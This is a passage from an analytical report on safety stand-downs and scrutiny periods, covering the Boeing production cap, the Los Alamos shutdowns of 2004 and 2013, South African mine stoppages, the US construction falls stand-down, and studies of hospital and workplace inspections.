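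A production cap also gives the regulator influence for longer than a grounding does. Once the FAA lifts a grounding, the operator has what it wanted most. A cap that rises in steps gives Boeing a reason to keep its quality figures good, because the next increase depends on them. The agency also sought $3.1 million in fines over alleged violations around the time of the accident, but that is less than the price of one jet, so the prospect of building more jets was probably the stronger incentive.

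The drawback of a cap is that the factory keeps producing, including any faults its checks miss. Boeing kept delivering aircraft in 2024 while the FAA was finding breaches in how it built them, and passengers had to rely on the extra inspections. A lower rate also does little by itself to make people document a removal, since the 737 line was running well below its pre-2018 rate when workers left out the bolts. A cap may help more by limiting how many inexperienced people a factory has to absorb at once, but Boeing's improvement also came with new training, tighter rules and more inspectors, so it is impossible to tell how much the cap contributed.

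One objection to production caps is that they deprive suppliers of income and drive away skilled workers. A supplier that has bought machines and hired people for 52 aircraft a month cannot pay for them indefinitely with orders for 38. If it lays off experienced staff, the next increase in production will rely on beginners, and quality may suffer again. Boeing's loss of experience after 2019 shows that this can happen, but it followed a fall in production of more than 80%, from about 52 aircraft a month to fewer than ten. The 2024 cap let Boeing keep building at its pre-accident rate. The objection is therefore stronger against a long halt than against a cap near the current rate.

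The cap could have caused Boeing's trouble producing enough wings in 2026, since raising production is harder after a long period at a low rate. The pandemic or the strike could equally have caused it, and Boeing had struggled to reach even the capped rate until the second quarter of 2025.

A company can also combine the two approaches by restarting slowly after a stop. When the machinists' strike ended in late 2024, Boeing took four weeks to bring its factories back up to speed and used its safety management system to guide the restart, according to the FAA.

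## The Los Alamos laboratory shutdown of 2004

The director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains US nuclear weapons, halted nearly all work there in July 2004. Managers ranked the laboratory's activities by risk and let the safest resume first, and the restart took more than six months. Congress and its auditors examined the shutdown closely, so its costs and early results are better documented than those of most stand-downs.

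### Why the director stopped work

On 7 July 2004, staff reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later, a laser injured a student's eye. The scientist in charge had been using the laser's flash lamp to light up particles in a chamber. According to Connon's *Los Alamos Laser Eye Investigation*, the scientist thought the part that produces the laser's powerful pulses was disabled and assumed it was safe to look into the chamber without eye protection.

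G. Peter Nanos, a retired admiral who had run the laboratory since January 2003, stopped work with removable classified media on 15 July and nearly all other work the next day. He blamed "cowboys" who ignored the rules. The Spokesman-Review quoted him as saying that anyone who found the rules silly should "please resign now and save me the trouble".

Senior managers said they were also worried about a longer trend. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that the laboratory had 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. That rise is weak evidence of a trend, because two years with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much nearly a quarter of the time. Some individual incidents were more alarming. In March 2004 a crane hit an overhead power line and nearly killed several workers.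 Plutonium had contaminated two employees the previous August, and the laboratory had not finished correcting the causes when the shutdown began.

By mid-August, news outlets were reporting that the missing disks had never existed. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, confirmed this in January 2005, according to AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005). Staff had created inventory numbers for two disks that were never made, then falsified records to hide the mistake. No secrets were lost, but the falsified records gave some support to Nanos's complaint that people were ignoring the rules. NNSA cut the University of California's $8.7 million annual fee for running the laboratory by more than $5 million.

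### A restart in order of risk

Managers from the laboratory and NNSA divided the work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level. The table uses GAO's figures.

| Risk level | Activities | Examples | Approved to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 341 | Office work, unclassified computing | 75% by 31 July; all by 18 August |
| 2 (moderate) | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial tasks | 83% by 25 October; all by 16 December |
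| 3 (high) | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or removable classified media | 21% by 25 October; 47% by 16 December; 78% by 3 February |

For low-risk work, supervisors met each employee individually to confirm that they were committed to the rules and had done the required reading and training, and a senior laboratory manager could then approve the restart. For moderate and high-risk work, staff first assessed their own activity, and a board of laboratory managers and NNSA officials checked whether they had dealt with the problems. High-risk work also needed a separate review of the facility. Nanos and the manager of NNSA's local office both had to approve each of these restarts, and work with removable classified media also needed approval from the Deputy Secretary of Energy.

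The reviews identified 430 problems that staff had to fix before resuming work and another 3,047 that could wait. On 31 January 2005 Nanos announced that the laboratory was back at work, with a few exceptions. The shutdown officially ended on 27 May, when the last activities completed their reviews.

This method let 89% of the activities resume within five weeks, while reviewers spent longer on the dangerous ones. It also gave a federal agency, NNSA, the power to refuse a restart. But NNSA needed the laboratory's work to meet its own weapons deadlines, so it was less independent of the laboratory than the FAA was of Boeing.

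Managers could also exempt an activity from the halt if they considered it essential to the laboratory's mission or to running the site safely. Exempt activities continued under special oversight and were supposed to go through the same reviews later.

### What the shutdown cost

The laboratory put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, while NNSA calculated an upper limit of $370 million. These amounts equal about 6% and 19% of the laboratory's operating costs for fiscal 2004.

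Most of the gap between the laboratory's and NNSA's estimates of the shutdown's cost comes from how they counted people who had partly returned to work. GAO gives the example of a unit with labour costs of $10,000 a day that spends 40% of its time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, the laboratory counted $6,000 a day as the cost of the shutdown. NNSA kept counting the full $10,000 until all three kinds of work had resumed. The laboratory also left out administrative support for work that was still suspended. Including it would have raised the laboratory's estimate to about $155 million.

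Neither estimate is accurate, because for the first five months staff did not record how much time they spent on the shutdown. Some scientists used the time to write papers or catch up on low-risk projects, so their pay was not entirely wasted. But both estimates leave out the later cost of fixing the 3,047 remaining problems. NNSA challenged only $14.3 million of the costs, so taxpayers paid for most of the shutdown.

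The halt also disrupted work elsewhere. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not build 300 planned warhead components because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. Some international nuclear inspectors went into the field without training that Los Alamos was supposed to provide. The shutdown also delayed repairs to the second of two X-ray machines at a major test facility, pushing back the machine's planned start date by six months. Still, managers told GAO that almost all the delayed programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005.

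The laboratory recovered from the shutdown partly by working faster. It planned to make 12 months' worth of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, in 10 months. Computer simulation staff regularly worked overtime, and weapons programmes left less time to analyse test results. The shutdown therefore increased production pressure afterwards in some of the laboratory's most hazardous work.

### Did the laboratory need a shock?

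Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked at the laboratory for 32 years, argued in *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (2004) that Nanos had misjudged the staff. He compared injury and illness rates at seven Energy Department laboratories. From 2000 onwards, Los Alamos had the best record among comparable laboratories and did better than DuPont, a chemical company known for its safety. In Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004), he said that spending one day on safety and one on security might have been useful, but that shutting down for two months made no sense.

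Nanos had said the laboratory's safety record was worse than average. NNSA officials were more concerned about warning signs of rare, severe accidents than about ordinary injuries. Both sides could be right, because most of the laboratory's activities were low-risk, and its overall injury rate could be good even if a few buildings were seriously dangerous. Holian also found that the laboratory did no worse on serious accidents, but these are so rare that luck can greatly affect the comparison.

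Nanos had other evidence that the culture was a problem. A 2001 report to the laboratory's management found that employees saw excessive safety and security rules as an obstacle to their science. The manager of NNSA's local office thought the laboratory was ten years behind other Energy Department sites in implementing safety practices.

However, this does not show that Nanos needed to stop everything. Before July, the same manager and the laboratory's leaders had discussed a series of smaller stand-downs at individual facilities but had not agreed on a plan. Smaller stand-downs would have let most of the office workers and theorists keep working. But they might have been too weak, since the laboratory had stopped some operations at its plutonium facility after the August 2003 contamination and had still not finished the repairs 11 months later.

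The shutdown clearly damaged relations with staff. The laboratory suspended 23 people and later fired four and punished eight others. At first, some scientists were willing to cooperate. In Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004), one programme manager called the process "a slightly bitter pill" but said people were glad to give their views. By November, many complained that Nanos had overreacted and insulted them.

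Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (2005) reports that 59% of the magazine's 414 subscribers at the laboratory never received the issue with Holian's article. Holian said that almost everybody assumed malice, whereas a couple of years earlier they would have blamed the mailroom. A spokesman denied that managers had withheld the magazine.

More employees also asked for advice about retiring, and Holian decided to leave. Staff had other reasons to go besides the shutdown. The government was about to open the university's contract to competition for the first time in more than 60 years, and staff were worried about their pensions. Nanos resigned in May 2005, according to Physics Today's *Nanos Leaves Los Alamos* (2005).

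### The first months back at work

Just over four weeks after Nanos announced the full restart, work on a leaking waste tank exposed three contractors to plutonium. Jerry Paul, NNSA's deputy head, told Congress that the laboratory could have prevented the exposure by doing what it had promised during the restart. Staff had marked roughly three safety actions at that facility as complete without completing them, and NNSA had not noticed, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

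NNSA later checked about 400 actions that the laboratory had needed to take before restarting, and found that it had properly completed all but eight, or 98%. Even eight failures could matter, because a few false signatures had been enough to leave workers in danger.

The exemption for essential work may also have contributed. A radiation technician had let the workers take off contaminated respirators that no one had yet wiped down. Bart Stupak, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the hearing, said the technician had received no retraining during the shutdown because the laboratory had classed radiation protection as essential. If so, some of the people whose work most affected other workers' safety went without retraining.

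The shutdown was better at finding problems than at getting them fixed. By May 2005, more than 90 follow-up actions were overdue. NNSA acknowledged that reviewers had identified many of the same problems over the previous ten years, and that the laboratory had never fully carried out its plans to correct them.

The clearest improvement was in the control of classified media. The laboratory had cut its stock of removable disks, drives and similar items from more than 80,000 to about 35,000 before the shutdown, and it cut the stock to 20,000 during the shutdown. Staff moved the remaining items into 20 central libraries run by security specialists. Energy Department inspectors found significant improvements in November 2004 and further progress the following March. This change should last better than a promise to be careful, because it left fewer items to lose. But three-quarters of the reduction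 came before the shutdown, so Nanos's order can account for only part of it.

### The security breach of 2006

In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from the laboratory, and hundreds of classified documents were found in the worker's home. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) describes the breach as the latest in a series of high-profile security incidents over almost a decade. Having fewer disks made them easier to track but did not stop someone from deliberately taking information home. The breach counts against any claim that the shutdown had solved the laboratory's wider security problem, though it does not show that the new disk controls had failed.

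Federal supervision may have weakened as well. During the shutdown, NNSA had authorised more than 40 extra staff to oversee and assist the restart. By early 2007 it was running a pilot programme that handed oversight to the contractor, according to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee*. Brian led a watchdog group that had long criticised the laboratory, so NNSA might have described the programme differently. The Energy Secretary had asked the head of NNSA to step down earlier in the month that Brian testified.

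### The 2013 pause at the plutonium facility

In 2013, the laboratory began a much longer halt at PF-4, its main plutonium building. The concern was a criticality accident, an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction that starts when too much plutonium is in one place or when plutonium is arranged in the wrong way. The radiation can kill people nearby. To prevent such an accident, staff limit how much material they keep together and follow strict rules about its position and surroundings.

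In May 2013, staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the Energy Department but cannot give it orders, reviewed how the laboratory followed these rules. The Board (2013) reported significant violations of federal requirements and industry standards, some of them long-standing. The laboratory had first paused operations in a single room. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* reports that Neile Miller, then acting head of NNSA, urged the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, to shut down the plutonium work immediately. McMillan paused the facility's programme work on 27 June.

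Recorded violations had also increased. The laboratory had 15 criticality infractions in the first half of 2013, compared with 16 in all of 2011 and 15 in all of 2012, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4*. The group campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, but the counts come from the safety board. If the rate had stayed constant, there would have been only about a 3% chance of so many of the infractions falling in the last six months. Closer inspection could explain part of the rise.

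Before anyone could authorise a restart after the pause, staff had to complete corrective actions and managers had to verify them, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Responses Regarding Criticality Safety Controls At Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The restart went slowly, and in September 2014 only some of the work had resumed, with no date for the rest, according to Jacobson (2014), in *No Timeline Yet for Restart of Operations at LANL Plutonium Facility*.

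The Department of Energy's independent inspectors published *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016) while they were still assessing the restart. They found that procedures, labels and training had improved significantly. But many of the criticality safety problems had been known since 2006, according to a trade report republished by the Los Alamos Study Group. Earlier analyses had also blamed weak management commitment and a loss of staff and knowledge so serious that it threatened the criticality safety programme.

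That date makes the 2004 shutdown look less effective. Work with nuclear materials had gone through the strictest reviews, which ended only in 2005, so either the reviewers missed the criticality problems, the laboratory did not fix them, or they arose within about a year. By 2013, though, a different contractor was running the laboratory, so the second halt cannot show whether the staff Nanos had criticised went back to their old habits.

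The loss of specialists also partly supports the scientists' warning that driving people away can make a laboratory less safe, but there is no evidence that these specialists left because of the 2004 shutdown.

### More plutonium work

In 2005 Los Alamos was preparing to make 10 to 20 plutonium pits a year. In 2018 the government announced a plan that called for at least 30. The laboratory therefore had to expand some of its most dangerous work in the building where it had struggled to restart operations a few years earlier.

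Press reports listed by the Los Alamos Study Group describe a series of problems in early 2024. Several radioactive contamination incidents occurred around the plutonium facility in January, and two more cases of skin contamination were reported in early February. The laboratory's director publicly addressed the incidents that month. The safety board also warned that fire sprinklers for gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, could cause a criticality accident, because water can make a chain reaction more likely. In April the board's chair wrote with concerns about glovebox safety, and the press reported two mishaps in a single day.

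These reports show that serious hazards remained, but not that the work had become more dangerous. More people handling more plutonium will have more accidents even if each task is as safe as before. A fair test would compare contaminations per hour of glovebox work before and after production increased.

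## Mine stoppages in South Africa and the annual construction stand-down

Deaths are more common in mining and construction than in naval aviation or spaceflight, so annual counts are more informative. The two industries also stop work in very different ways. In 2007 a South African platinum company closed its deadliest mines for about a week. The country's inspectors can also close a mine against its owner's wishes. In the United States, builders pause work every May to talk about falls.

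### The closure at Rustenburg

Twelve people died at Anglo Platinum's Rustenburg mines in the first half of 2007, five of them within two weeks. On 18 June the company, then the world's largest platinum producer, announced that it would stop underground production there. Anglo American's *Anglo Platinum announces production suspension* (2007) describes this as a decision that Anglo Platinum's managers made in consultation with Anglo American, its parent company, although the credit usually goes to Cynthia Carroll, who had become Anglo American's chief executive earlier that year.

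Each shaft closed for five to seven days. The company staggered the closures over five weeks so that managers could spend more time with employees. According to Anglo Platinum's annual report for 2007, managers discussed safety with unions and with employees at all levels, carried out full inspections and fixed whatever fell short of company standards. CBS News' *Don't Tell Cynthia Carroll that Mining is Man's Work* reports that the company retrained the mine's 28,000 employees.

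The closure mostly reinforced existing standards. Broader changes came in a three-year plan that began in 2008. The plan included standards for the risks most likely to kill, training for managers, and language lessons so that supervisors and workers could understand each other.

The company also planned to review its incentives. Frans Baleni, secretary general of the National Union of Mineworkers, said that miners earned low basic wages plus bonuses for meeting production targets, which encouraged them to cut corners, according to the Mail & Guardian's *All change at Anglo* (2007). A week of inspections does not change that incentive, which returns as soon as the shaft reopens. Still, the union fully supported the closure, and the company said it intended to protect workers' pay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Angloplat puts people before profit*.

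Ralph Havenstein, Anglo Platinum's chief executive, resigned at the end of July, saying that the company needed new leadership to reach its safety goals. The directors responsible for mining and processing retired the same year, though the company did not link their retirements to the deaths.

Anglo Platinum had predicted that the closure would lose it 10,000 to 15,000 ounces of platinum, but the mines restarted slowly and it lost 38,000, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Safety first as AngloPlat reviews output* (2007). That was about 1.5% of the year's output, worth roughly R690 million at the company's average revenue per ounce. High metal prices made the loss easier to bear, and Anglo Platinum still reported record earnings for 2007. A company under financial strain might have reopened sooner.

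Deaths at Rustenburg fell from 12 in the first half of the year to four in the second. If the risk had stayed the same all year, the chance of four or fewer of the 16 deaths falling in the second half would have been about 4%. But the company closed the mines because of a run of deaths, so some improvement was likely anyway. Deaths at its other operations also fell, from six to three, although the company had extended similar safety measures to them.

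Injury figures would have been misleading, because the company's rate of injuries that caused lost working time fell by 19% in 2007 while deaths rose from 18 to 25.

### The agreement with unions and the government

The Mail & Guardian's *AngloPlat shuts mine shaft after worker killed* (2007) reported that the company closed a shaft at Rustenburg after another worker died there in October 2007. The mineworkers' union held a protest march in December. Anglo American then invited the unions and the minister responsible for mining to a safety summit in April 2008, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Minister* (2008).

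The summit led to a joint steering group of the company, three unions and the government department that regulates mines (Anglo American, 2011). Carroll said Anglo American could not change the culture without them. The group gave the unions a regular way to raise problems with senior managers and the regulator. Baleni had complained in 2007 that mining companies did not engage with unions on safety.

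Engineering News' *Strides made in mine safety, but more should be done* reports that the partners were still holding summits more than a decade later, so the agreement continued after Carroll left in 2013. It kept people outside the company involved after the closure ended, though its survival is not a measure of safety.

Anglo American credits this cooperation with much of its later improvement. Deaths across the group, which also mined coal, iron ore and other metals in many countries, fell from 44 in 2006 to 19 in 2009, according to Anglo American (2010). There were 13 in 2012. But the group sold more than $11 billion of assets under Carroll, so part of the fall may reflect a smaller business. Carroll said in Hitachi's *Interview with Ms.Cynthia Carroll* that getting people to change permanently takes a long time and that the work was still going on.

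### Stoppages ordered by inspectors

Section 54 of South Africa's Mine Health and Safety Act applies when an inspector has reason to believe that something at a mine endangers, or may endanger, anyone there. The inspector can give any instruction necessary to protect people, including an order to close one working area or the whole mine. The University of Cape Town's *The Mine Health and Safety Report* (2018) explains that Section 55 offers a milder option, a notice instructing the company to comply with the law.

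By late 2007, inspectors had begun to interrupt Anglo Platinum's production after accidents. The company, by then called Anglo American Platinum, had 36 safety stoppages in 2010 and 81 in 2011. Its chief executive, Neville Nicolau, said it lost 109,000 ounces of platinum in 2011 to stoppages unrelated to any death, according to Mining Weekly's *Govt stops deny Amplats 109 000 nonfatal ounces* (2012). That was about 4% of the year's output.

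The Chamber of Mines, which represented the industry, estimated that Section 54 orders cost its members R13.63 billion in revenue between 2012 and 2015. Miningmx's *Section 54s cost SA mines R4.8bn in 2015* (2016) puts the 2015 loss at R4.84 billion, about 65% more than the average for the previous three years. These are industry estimates, and lost revenue overstates the cost if a mine can later extract the same ore.

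Nicolau also argued that sudden, repeated stoppages made underground mines more dangerous. This is plausible, because miners who depend on production bonuses have a reason to hurry after losing several days. Los Alamos sped up some hazardous work after its shutdown. To test the argument, researchers would need to compare accidents in the days after a stoppage with accidents on other days at the same shafts. Annual totals are not enough, partly because inspectors often close a mine after a death, so years with more deaths are likely to have more stoppages too.

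Deaths fell after the Rustenburg mines reopened, but that does not settle the question either. The company had planned and staggered that closure, whereas Nicolau was objecting to unplanned ones.

Companies also complained about inconsistent enforcement. Mining lawyer Warren Beech said in the Engineering News article *Enforcement of Section 54 stoppages ‘unclear, inconsistent’* that it was often unclear when an order was justified. If managers cannot tell what will trigger a stoppage, the threat of one gives them less guidance about what to fix.

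Xolile Mbonambi, then the acting chief inspector of mines, replied that the stoppages were necessary because they kept workers out of unsafe areas and gave mines a chance to fix them. In Engineering News' *‘Major setback’ as year-to-date mining fatalities top 61*, he urged employers not to value profit margins above workers' lives. Protecting workers and fixing hazards are good reasons to close a dangerous area, but they don't show that inspectors need to close the rest of the mine.

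### The 2016 court ruling

That issue reached the Labour Court after inspectors visited AngloGold Ashanti's Kopanang gold mine on 17 October 2016. The law firm Werksmans notes that they had examined only a small part of the mine. They found safety breaches on one level but ordered the whole mine to close.

Judge André van Niekerk suspended the order in November. He found that closing the entire mine was disproportionate (Miningmx, *Download the Labour Court judgement regarding AngloGold*) and said the inspectorate had acted "outside of the bounds of rationality" (Creamer, 2016, *Labour Court criticises mines inspectors for irrational safety enforcement*). Under the ruling, inspectors could still stop dangerous work, but they would have to match the size of a stoppage to the danger. The managers who restarted Los Alamos had applied a similar principle when they let office work resume months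 before work with plutonium.

The Chamber of Mines welcomed the clearer limits. Some companies also wanted compensation. Sibanye Gold was reportedly planning to claim R26 million from the government over stoppages at a platinum mine, according to Mining Weekly's *Mine safety a casualty of too many distractions, say unions*. The union Solidarity said the conflict between companies and inspectors was distracting from safety.

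There is little evidence of how the ruling changed enforcement. Mining Weekly's *Miners report improved production results* reports that Lonmin, another platinum producer, lost 71% fewer tonnes to Section 54 stoppages in the last quarter of 2016, but the ruling came halfway through that quarter. Deaths across the industry rose from 77 in 2015 to 88 in 2017, an increase that chance could explain, and then fell to 51 in 2019. If narrower stoppages made mines more dangerous, the effect was too small to see in these totals.

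### What reduced the deaths

The table shows deaths at Anglo Platinum's managed operations alongside deaths at all South African mines. The company's figures for 2008 and 2009 come from Anglo Platinum's results, and most of the later ones come from Anglo American Platinum (2012) and the company's *Sustainable Development Report 2014*. The 2016 and 2019 counts come from its *2016 supplementary report* and *Annual Results 2019*.

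The national counts for 2006 and 2007 come from *Safety in South African Mines*, a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop. The other counts come from the University of Cape Town's *UCT assists Anglo to improve safety in mines* (2009), Engineering News' *Mine fatalities reach all-time low, occupational disease incidences fall 3%* (2016), the South African Government's *Statement on the release of the 2019 Mine Health and Safety Statistics*, and Mining Technology.

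| Year | Company deaths | Company workforce | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Safety stoppages at the company | Deaths at all South African mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 24 | | | | |
| 2006 | 18 | | | | 199 |
| 2007 | 25 | | | | 221 |
| 2008 | 18 | 85,000 | 21 | | 168 |
| 2009 | 13 | | | | |
| 2010 | | | | 36 | |
| 2011 | 12 | 58,000 | 21 | 81 | |
| 2012 | 7 | | | | |
| 2013 | 6 | 49,816 | 12 | 70 | |
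| 2014 | 3 | 49,763 | 6 | 36 | 84 |
| 2015 | | | | | 77 |
| 2016 | 7 | | | | |
| 2017 | | | | | 88 |
| 2018 | | | | | About 81 |
| 2019 | 0 | | | | 51 |

The company reported in 2012 that its deaths had fallen by 52% since 2007, but 2007 was an unusually bad year. In 2008, the first full year after the closure, the company had 18 deaths, the same number as in 2006. Mining deaths across the country fell by 16% between 2006 and 2008.

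Most of the next decline in deaths reflects a smaller workforce. Between 2008 and 2011 deaths fell by a third, from 18 to 12, but the number of employees and contractors also fell by about a third, so the death rate stayed at about 21 per 100,000 workers. The drop in deaths matters, but the work was apparently no safer for those who remained.

The death rate fell after 2011. At the 2011 rate, the smaller workforce would have had about 18 deaths in 2013 and 2014 combined, after allowing for a five-month strike at roughly 60% of operations in 2014. It had nine, and chance would produce a total that low only about 1.5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, but the improvement came more than four years after the Rustenburg closure.

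Two kinds of stoppage preceded that improvement. On 3 November 2011, Anglo American Platinum stopped all its operations for the day and began a safety campaign (Anglo American Platinum, 2011). Twelve workers had died that year by then, and nobody died in the rest of it. At the earlier rate, there was about a 10% chance of no further deaths that year. Inspectors also ordered far more stoppages in 2011 than in 2010, including 32 in the last quarter, according to Miningmx's *DMR task team to review safety stoppages*. We cannot separate the effects of the company's campaign from those of the inspectors' orders using the annual figures.

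New equipment is another explanation for the drop in deaths. Falling rock has long been the leading cause of death in South African mines, and Daily Maverick (2025) reports that overhead nets and bolts greatly reduced these deaths. Machines also replaced people in some of the most dangerous areas. At Anglo Platinum, falling rock killed nine people in 2007 and one in 2014, so better roof support can account for at most eight of the 22 fewer deaths.

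Deaths involving transport and machinery fell from six to one over the same period, and the company had installed technology to prevent collisions between underground locomotives. Deaths from other causes fell from ten to one, so equipment for rock falls and transport probably does not explain the whole improvement.

Even physical protection such as nets and bolts did not produce a steady decline in deaths from falling rock. Falling rock killed six people in South African mines in 2022 and 13 in 2024. Such small numbers vary by chance, and nets and bolts protect people only where a mine has installed and maintained them.

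The strongest evidence of a lasting change at a single organisation in these industries comes from Anglo Platinum, but it is much stronger evidence for the effect of several years of safety work than for that of the week-long closure. The company had seven deaths in 2016, so even the low figure for 2014 did not last. It had its first year without a death in 2019. However, it had planned since 2014 to sell the Rustenburg mines, so its later figures may be weak evidence about the shafts it closed in 2007.

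The main evidence for Section 54 is the national decline in mining deaths, which fell by 77% between 2007 and 2019, far more than chance could explain. Mining Weekly's *South Africa's mining sector records lowest fatality rate ever in 2024* reports a further record low. Stoppages probably prevented some accidents by keeping workers out of unsafe places. But companies also introduced new equipment during those years, and a smaller national workforce would also have reduced deaths. Inspectors chose which mines to stop, so simply comparing those mines with others would be misleading. Assigning visits at random, as researchers have done with workplace inspections elsewhere, would give a fairer comparison.

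### The annual stand-down against falls

The US National Safety Stand-Down to Prevent Falls in Construction is voluntary, so it relies on persuading employers to take part. The workplace regulator OSHA, a federal research institute and the Center for Construction Research and Training (CPWR) have promoted it every year since 2014. Participating employers pause work to talk with employees about fall hazards, and may also inspect equipment or demonstrate harnesses and other protection (CDC, 2026). One event in 2025 included donuts, true stories of falls and gift cards for correct answers.

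The *2025 Safety Stand-Down Evaluation Report* (Greenberg, 2026) counts participation through certificates that employers can request from OSHA. Employers reported reaching 770,193 workers in 2014 and more than a million in 2015. Annual participation was between about 416,000 and 464,000 from 2019 to 2024, then fell to 301,038 in 2025, the lowest total on record. The number of events fell by 43% in 2025.

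These figures include more than construction workers. CPWR's *The National Campaign to Prevent Falls in Construction* found that government organisations made up a much larger share of participants in 2015 than in the first year. In 2025, about 30% of the workers reached worked for employers that listed themselves as government or non-construction. The totals also miss some people, because some companies take part without requesting a certificate.

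The campaign has had trouble reaching the workers it considers most at risk, including home builders, employees of small firms, and Hispanic and immigrant workers. Residential construction accounted for only 6% of the people reached in 2025. Fewer than 8% of participants requested a certificate in Spanish, but this is a weak measure because an employer can hold an event in Spanish and request an English certificate.

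The evaluations measure attendance, activities and satisfaction. On OSHA's form, employers report what they did, how it went and what results they expect, but not whether fewer people fell afterwards. Most comments were positive, but employers volunteer both to take part and to answer, so those who found the event useless are probably underrepresented.

National figures show no sign of a large benefit. Construction had 52.7% more deaths from falls to a lower level in 2022 than in 2011, and its death rate from such falls was 13.3% higher. These changes imply that the amount of work grew by about 35%, which explains much of the increase in deaths but not the higher rate. *2022 Safety Stand-Down Evaluation Report* (Greenberg, 2023) put deaths from falls at 353 in 2020, and there were 405 in 2023.

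The rising rate does not prove that the stand-down failed, because the rate might have risen further without it. The comparison also starts three years before the first event, and most of the workers at greatest risk may never have attended one. But neither the evaluations nor the national figures show an initial reduction in falls, so there is no gain to track over time.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. About three-quarters of participants in 2025 had taken part before, so researchers could ask the same firms each year about falls, harness use and unsafe ladders, and compare their answers with those of similar firms that had not joined. OSHA's raw data are erased annually, which makes it much harder to follow a firm from year to year.

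## Controlled studies of short periods of scrutiny

Researchers have rarely compared organisations that held a stand-down with similar ones that did not. They have made similar comparisons for hospital inspections, workplace inspections and police crackdowns, which also put people under unusual scrutiny for a short time. Normal work continued during all of these, so the studies can show the effects of attention and repairs but not the added effect of stopping work.

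### Hospital inspection weeks

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects each one without warning every 18 to 36 months. For about a week, its inspectors watch how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and keep notes. Hospitals that perform badly can face penalties or lose their accreditation, according to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*.

In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared about 245,000 Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks between 2008 and 2012 with 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before and after. Each hospital served as its own control. Stand-downs usually follow a bad spell, but the Joint Commission inspects hospitals on a cycle, so a return to the average is unlikely to explain an improvement during inspections.

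Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the estimated gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That is about one fewer death per 830 admissions, or roughly 290 in the whole sample. The researchers reshuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes this produced. At major teaching hospitals the gap was 0.38 points, though that estimate was less precise.

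Hospital mortality fell at the start of the inspection week and returned to its previous level at the end, according to a summary of the work by Barnett and colleagues. The improvement had therefore almost entirely disappeared within three weeks. A hospital has an inspection week at most once every 78 weeks, so the effect on its death rate over the whole cycle is tiny.

Infections and other safety measures that inspectors look at did not change significantly. The researchers did not observe staff directly, but they suspect that staff were more careful because somebody was watching. If so, vigilance saved lives only while the scrutiny lasted, and the study is a good test of the part of a stand-down that relies on vigilance.

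The comparison would miss anything hospitals do all year because an inspector might turn up. Studies of accreditation as a whole have had mixed results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, counted 15 studies that found better clinical outcomes and five that found no benefit. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, which used a comparison group, found no significant improvement overall and a possible rise in hospital deaths.

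Figures can be misleading when bad results trigger the scrutiny. In England, a national monitoring system sends an alert when a hospital has unusually many deaths. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the excess risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert and was gone within 18 months. Much of this fall might have happened without the alert, even though it looks far more impressive than a drop of 0.12 points.

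### Workplace inspections

California's workplace safety agency randomly chooses some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones, using data from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell about 9.5% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell 26%. Inspections had no detectable effect on sales, employment or whether a firm survived.

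Levine (2012) told Congress that the analysis was like that of a clinical trial. A US Department of Labor review, which has the same title as the paper, rated the evidence only moderate. The researchers did not have the list the agency had drawn the firms from, so they had to find comparison firms themselves. Their 9.5% figure is an average over the years after an inspection, so it cannot show how quickly the benefit faded.

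A larger federal study had a better comparison group. OSHA used to list workplaces with high injury rates each year, and when a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software picked some at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces that stood to gain most, which is a reason not to treat every site alike.

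*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, gives a smaller figure. It reports the analysis the researchers committed to in advance, which covered the inspection year and the next three years. Serious injuries fell by 3% at workplaces the lottery chose and by 4% at those inspectors visited. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time.

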